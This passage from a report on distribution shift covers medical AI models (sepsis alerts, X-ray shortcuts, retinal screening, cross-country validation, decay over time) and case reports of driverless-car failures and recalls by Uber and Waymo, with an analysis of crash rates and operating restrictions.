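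They then checked, for each hour of a stay, whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated a common remedy for excessive alerts, which is to silence the model for eight hours after each one. The AUROC then fell to 0.53 because early false alarms suppressed later warnings that would have been correct. These differences arose within one set of patients, so they don't reflect a distribution shift, yet they are larger than the differences between hospitals in the four-system study.

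### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. Their images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University. About 1% of the NIH images showed pneumonia, compared with 34% of those from Mount Sinai.

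In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data, a program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would have had an AUROC of 0.86 for detecting pneumonia. Such a ranking was easy to learn, because a neural network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. A pneumonia model trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-back images from them and 0.82 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because that data contained only about 40 cases of pneumonia. In two of the paper's five comparisons between internal and external data, performance did not fall significantly.

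During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers assembled training data by combining X-rays of infected patients from one collection with X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined the resulting models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The models' AUROC was above 0.99 on held-back images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. DeGrave et al. highlighted the parts of each image that influenced the prediction and found that the networks relied partly on text markers at the edges and on how patients had been positioned.

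These shortcuts are spurious correlations, like the grass behind the cows, so external validation reveals them only if the correlations fail in the new data. For example, a network that recognises portable scanners could seem to detect severe disease in every hospital that uses them mainly for patients too ill to walk. Finlayson and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner and the technician who operated it.

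### Eye screening in Thailand

A shift can also burden patients without causing wrong diagnoses. Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is an observational study of its use in 11 Thai clinics.

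The designers made the system reject poor-quality photographs so that it would not guess about unclear images. Nurses often took pictures in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. The clinics had to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see no sign of disease, so patients had to make extra journeys and take time off work. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

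In a later trial, the system remained accurate on the images it assessed. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. Clinics still had difficulty taking adequate photographs, and poor images were one reason they referred nearly a third of patients.

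### Validation across countries

Some models lose nearly all their predictive ability in another country. Technology Networks' *AI Tools Help Predict Patient Outcomes in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a model, built on data from 46,918 cardiac-arrest patients in Japan, that predicts whether a patient's brain will recover. When researchers applied it to 243 patients in Vietnam, it ranked high-risk patients above low-risk ones only about 46% of the time, no better than chance. After they adapted the model using local data, the figure rose to about 80%.

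*Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (2024) tested models from the UK at two Vietnamese hospitals. The AUROC was 0.58 at the first and 0.52 at the second. Further training on some of the first hospital's data raised these to 0.71 and 0.65, although the second hospital had contributed no data. After this training, the models detected more of the positive cases, but at the first hospital they did not become better at ruling out negative ones.

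When a model is less accurate abroad, flaws in the model may be to blame as well as differences between patients. *Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* tested a model of perinatal death (death of the baby shortly before or after birth) on women in Ghana with dangerously high blood pressure. Its AUROC was 0.52. The researchers list several possible reasons, including different patients, treatments and methods of data collection, weaknesses in the original model, and predictors it left out. Such weaknesses might also have made the model do badly on new patients in its country of origin.

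The newest evidence, from late 2026, is less extreme. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of a model that sorts pregnant women by health risk. The model combines several standard methods and uses features such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. The researchers trained it on Asian datasets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

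| | Internal test | Nigerian records |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| High-risk women detected, at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Average calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

At this setting, the model would miss about 26 of every 100 high-risk women in Nigeria, compared with 4 in the internal test. Its predicted risks were also wrong by an average of 23 percentage points. Calibration is often easier to fix than ranking, because a hospital with some local outcome data can adjust the risk assigned to each score without retraining the model. Yesil reports that simple recalibration helped, and that logistic regression held up better than the more complex combination.

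The overall AUROC of 0.865 is still well above chance, so "fail" is too strong a word for the result. The choice of training data mattered as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on one public source scored 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while models trained on another scored 0.816.

The model performed worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, where its AUROC was 0.581 and it wrongly flagged two thirds of the women who were not at high risk. That group contained only about 127 women, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.43 to 0.73. AUROC is also likely to fall somewhat in any group whose members have similar values of an important predictor, because that predictor can no longer separate them. Yesil describes the errors as affecting diabetic women, but a woman can have high glucose relative to other patients in the sample without having diabetes.

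Performance held up better for a warning score that predicts which emergency patients will deteriorate. *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score* (2025) tested two versions on data from a hospital in Boston. The simpler version used only vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across four outcomes. The full version used more features and scored 0.76 to 0.87, apparently because some of the extra features meant something different in the new hospital. After further training on just 1% of the Boston data, the full version scored 0.85 to 0.90 and outperformed the simpler one on three of the four outcomes.

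Local data improved results in each case where researchers tried it. This supports the theoretical point that a few labels from the deployment site can be more useful than many from elsewhere. It also means that a published external validation often measures the accuracy a new hospital would start with, not the accuracy it could reach with local data.

### Decay over time

A model can become less accurate over time even if it is used in the same hospital. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tested them on progressively later data. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset.

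That figure measures how many combinations declined, not how far or how fast. It also covers several industries, so it is not an estimate for hospitals. Some of the models declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. A hospital that checked a model once a year could miss an abrupt failure for months.

Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, detected no week-to-week decline in the performance of their sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, though they studied a shorter period. They trained the model on patients from the first five months of 2023 and tested it from March to August 2024.

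A medical model can also distort the data it is later retrained on, as in the bank example of performative prediction. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with certain blood results would develop a kidney injury, and that an alert lets doctors prevent half of these injuries. The records then show only 20 injuries, so a retrained model estimates a risk of 20%. If the alert only triggers at a risk of 30% or more, it no longer triggers for these patients, and injuries return to 40 per 100.

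I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive-care data in which using a model to predict kidney injury or death could impair both that model and others. One model can affect another because the treatment that prevents a kidney injury may also prevent a death. The simulation shows that this mechanism can work, but not how strong it is in hospitals where doctors ignore many of the alerts.

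Interviews give some idea of why developers do not catch such problems earlier. In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several African countries who worked on high-stakes uses, including health. They found that 92% had experienced at least one of what the researchers call data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes damage later.

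Common causes included instruments and surroundings that changed after data collection, developers' lack of expertise in the field where the model would be used, and poor documentation. The practitioners said they received more recognition for building models than for improving data. The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, not of projects, and these people were not a random sample. The interviews can help identify causes but cannot establish how often a medical model fails because of them.

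### From lost accuracy to harm

None of the sepsis validations discussed here showed that patients fared worse because of the model. A missed alert harms a patient only if an alert would have led to earlier treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence linking each hour of delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted 1,709 cases that the model missed, but doctors may have treated many of those patients promptly without its help. Multiplying the missed cases by a death rate would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm.

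False alarms can also cause harm if staff become so used to them that they ignore a correct one. The studies counted alerts, and nurses at Michigan reported that there were too many, but nobody counted the patients who were treated late as a result. Staff can also trust a system too much. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that relying on a computer system for reading mammograms made radiologists worse at detecting disease, although this harm did not necessarily involve a distribution shift.

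To measure harm directly, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the model. A hospital could, for example, switch on the model's alerts in different wards in a random order and compare deaths and time to treatment. Such a trial would measure the combined effect of the model and the staff's response to it. To learn whether a shift caused any harm, the researchers would also need to measure the model's accuracy before and after the shift, using the same definition of the disease.

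### Monitoring and updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Developers have traditionally needed new permission before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which made frequent retraining impractical. Since a December 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The developer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

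In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks developers for a plan that describes their intended changes, explains how they will test and introduce them, and assesses the risks. Such a plan suits foreseeable shifts, such as a new type of scanner. It would have been less useful in April 2020, when Michigan needed to act within weeks on a disease that had not existed when Epic developed its model.

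Rules for monitoring were less settled. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged developers to plan for monitoring after release, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices after sale, whether or not the devices use AI.

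Much of the work therefore falls to hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital have a committee with the authority to suspend a model, and an easy way for staff to report problems. They also suggest running a new model at first without showing its output to clinicians. The Mass General Brigham and Tufts evaluations used this approach, so the alerts could not influence the outcomes the researchers measured.

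Monitoring becomes harder once the alerts are on. The usual definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this effect and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new model's introduction. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because all four health systems had already been using the old model's alerts.

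## Case reports of driverless cars in rare situations

Driverless cars record what their sensors detect and how their software responds, so people investigating a crash can often work out which step failed. Researchers who find that a medical model has become less accurate seldom have such a record. But crash investigators pick their cases because something went wrong, so their reports cannot show how often failures occur.

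Two US federal agencies publish much of this evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes recall reports, which the manufacturers write. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that a company must file a recall for a safety defect even if a software update has already fixed it, so a recall need not take cars off the road.

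### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The table, based on the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, shows how the software interpreted the woman as the car approached.

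| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
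| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate that the object was crossing the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that bicycles would travel along their lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously tracked the person as a pedestrian.

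When the software finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid sudden reactions to false alarms. By then, the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during tests because Volvo's and Uber's radars might interfere with each other.

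The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

Uber could have foreseen the woman's crossing. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and operator training covered the hazard. A person walking beside a bicycle at night is a less common sight than a cyclist, so a lack of training examples may explain why the classification kept changing. But the discarded positions, the missing prediction and the delayed braking were design choices.

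Uber later changed all three and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In the company's own simulation of the crash, newer software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. That software also had other changes, so the simulation does not show which change mattered most.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes calculated that the waiting taxi was blocking the bus, so the taxi drove on.

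Austin's school district counted 19 violations in which Waymo's self-driving cars passed stopped school buses, including one while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November, it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for school buses.

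The cars had responded correctly to school buses at first, and the buses had not changed. If there was a distribution shift, it was inside the cars' software, where the part that decides when to move began to receive different predictions. A shortage of school buses in the training data did not cause the problem, though tests with more school buses might have exposed it.

The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo should be compared with drivers who sometimes fail to stop.

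In November 2026 NHTSA began to review the remedy, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed it. That alone does not show that the remedy failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year had passed since the update. If, for example, there were 20 incidents before the update and 30 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 2.5. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March, though a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

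### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a backlog of requests left some cars waiting in the road.

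San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during a December power outage. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a hearing where city officials cited company data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some cars may have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

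A single dark traffic signal was a familiar case that the cars had a rule for, but it was unusual for so many to be dark at once. Testing one car at one intersection would not reveal this problem. If remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number of requests from the usual 10 a minute to 80, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help waits 12 minutes. A system that refers doubtful cases to people can therefore fail when a shift makes many cases doubtful at the same time.

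Waymo paused its service and resumed it the next day. It then began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections with unlit traffic signals with less delay. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would shorten the wait for remote help, but an earthquake could cut the cars' connection to them.

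### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

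Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles in May, while it was still developing a permanent remedy. On the day of the incident, it had already restricted driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood.

The car detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so a warning that the scene was unfamiliar might have added little. If it had mistaken the water for dry road, this would have been a clear example of an unrecognised scene. The defect concerned faster roads, where stopping is itself dangerous, and the software may have given that danger too much weight. It may also have misjudged the water's depth, and so recognised the scene only in part. Waymo left the report's cause field blank.

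### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the Bay Area cars did this because they failed to recognise the zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo reported no collisions.

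Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, while human drivers' mistakes are more varied. One misleading closure can therefore produce a cluster of failures within hours.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The June update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

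The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to overtake a police car that was weaving slowly across the freeway to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, admits to finding the weaving confusing at first, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

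California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from cars driving into closed lanes, and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

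The June update evidently did not cover every way a freeway lane can close. Signs, cones and a weaving police car give drivers the same instruction but look very different. Each may be rare, but together they are common enough to matter, like the rare conditions in X-rays discussed earlier.

### Police hand signals

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction. These details come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a second-hand account of the filing. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also describes a car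 that followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

The car interpreted the hand signal correctly but wrongly stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight, much as Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions. In both cases, the sensors had collected the necessary information seconds before.

### Whether missing data caused the failures

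An older Waymo recall is a better example of a gap in recognition. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers because the software sometimes failed to detect them. The Phoenix ramp signs may be another example. In the flood, school bus and hand-signal cases, the cars detected the hazard but responded wrongly.

This distinction does not show why the cars failed. A thin chain may go undetected because it reflects little of the sensors' signal, however many chains the training data contain. A wrong response to a flood can come from sparse data, if the software learned how to respond from examples and few of them showed floods. The recall reports show that the cars failed in unusual situations, but not why, because they do not describe the training data. In the weather experiments, researchers could test the effect of the training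 data by deleting strong storms and retraining the model. Only Waymo could run the equivalent test on its cars, by adding or removing examples of floods and measuring how the car's behaviour changed.

### Crash rates and rare failures

Waymo calculates that its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. At the end of 2025, it reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. It put the reduction in serious crashes at 92% in June 2026 and 95% in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* cites Waymo's data for 170 million miles, in which its cars were "13 times safer" in crashes involving pedestrians, also a reduction of about 92%.

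Waymo has an interest in these figures, but NPR notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. The margin is also wide enough that if the true crash rate were three times as high as Waymo calculates, a 92% reduction would still be 76%.

A driverless car can have a low average crash rate and still perform very poorly in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles in both ordinary and rare conditions, while a driverless car has 0.08 per million miles in ordinary conditions and 100 per million in rare ones, which make up one mile in 10,000. Over 100 million miles, the human drivers would have 100 crashes and the driverless car about nine, of which one would be in rare conditions. If a disaster or a move to a new city made the rare conditions 100 times as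 common, the driverless car would have about 108 crashes, while the human drivers would still have 100.

Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described here. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, or delays an ambulance, does not add to the crash count, though the delay could lead to a death. To judge how well the cars handle school buses, one would need the share of encounters in which they drove past, and the same share for human drivers.

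An average safety record also doesn't settle how to judge a single injury. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Children are common near a school at drop-off time, and Waymo's average doesn't show whether a careful human driver would have avoided this child. Regulators do act on single events. They revoked the permit of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Cruise eventually ceased operations.

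### Restricting operating conditions

A company can reduce distribution shift by limiting where and when its cars drive, which keeps the cases in deployment closer to those it has tested. Engineers call the permitted roads, speeds, places and weather the operational design domain. Uber's test cars in Tempe could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. Such limits resemble abstention, but they do not depend on the model's confidence because the company sets them in advance.

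Companies can also impose restrictions quickly. Waymo limited driving on flood-prone roads on the day of the San Antonio incident, long before it had a permanent remedy. But restrictions reduce service, and Waymo's San Antonio operation was still suspended when IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reported on the recall. Cars that avoid floods also collect no new data on them, so the company must get examples another way, such as from simulation or a closed track.

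A restriction on where or when a car may drive itself works only if someone has thought of the dangerous condition and can tell when it is present. Uber's limits on roads and weather did not rule out meeting a woman crossing mid-block, and a power cut can begin while hundreds of cars are already on the road. Restrictions also have to be enforced, and while Uber's software prevented operators from starting it away from mapped routes, Uber relied on the operators to observe the weather limits.

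Restrictions also change what a crash rate measures. If Waymo's cars stay off flooded roads and freeways, its record contains no miles there, and a fair comparison with human drivers must leave out their miles in those conditions too. The resulting rate can reflect how safe the service is now, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the company lifted the limits.
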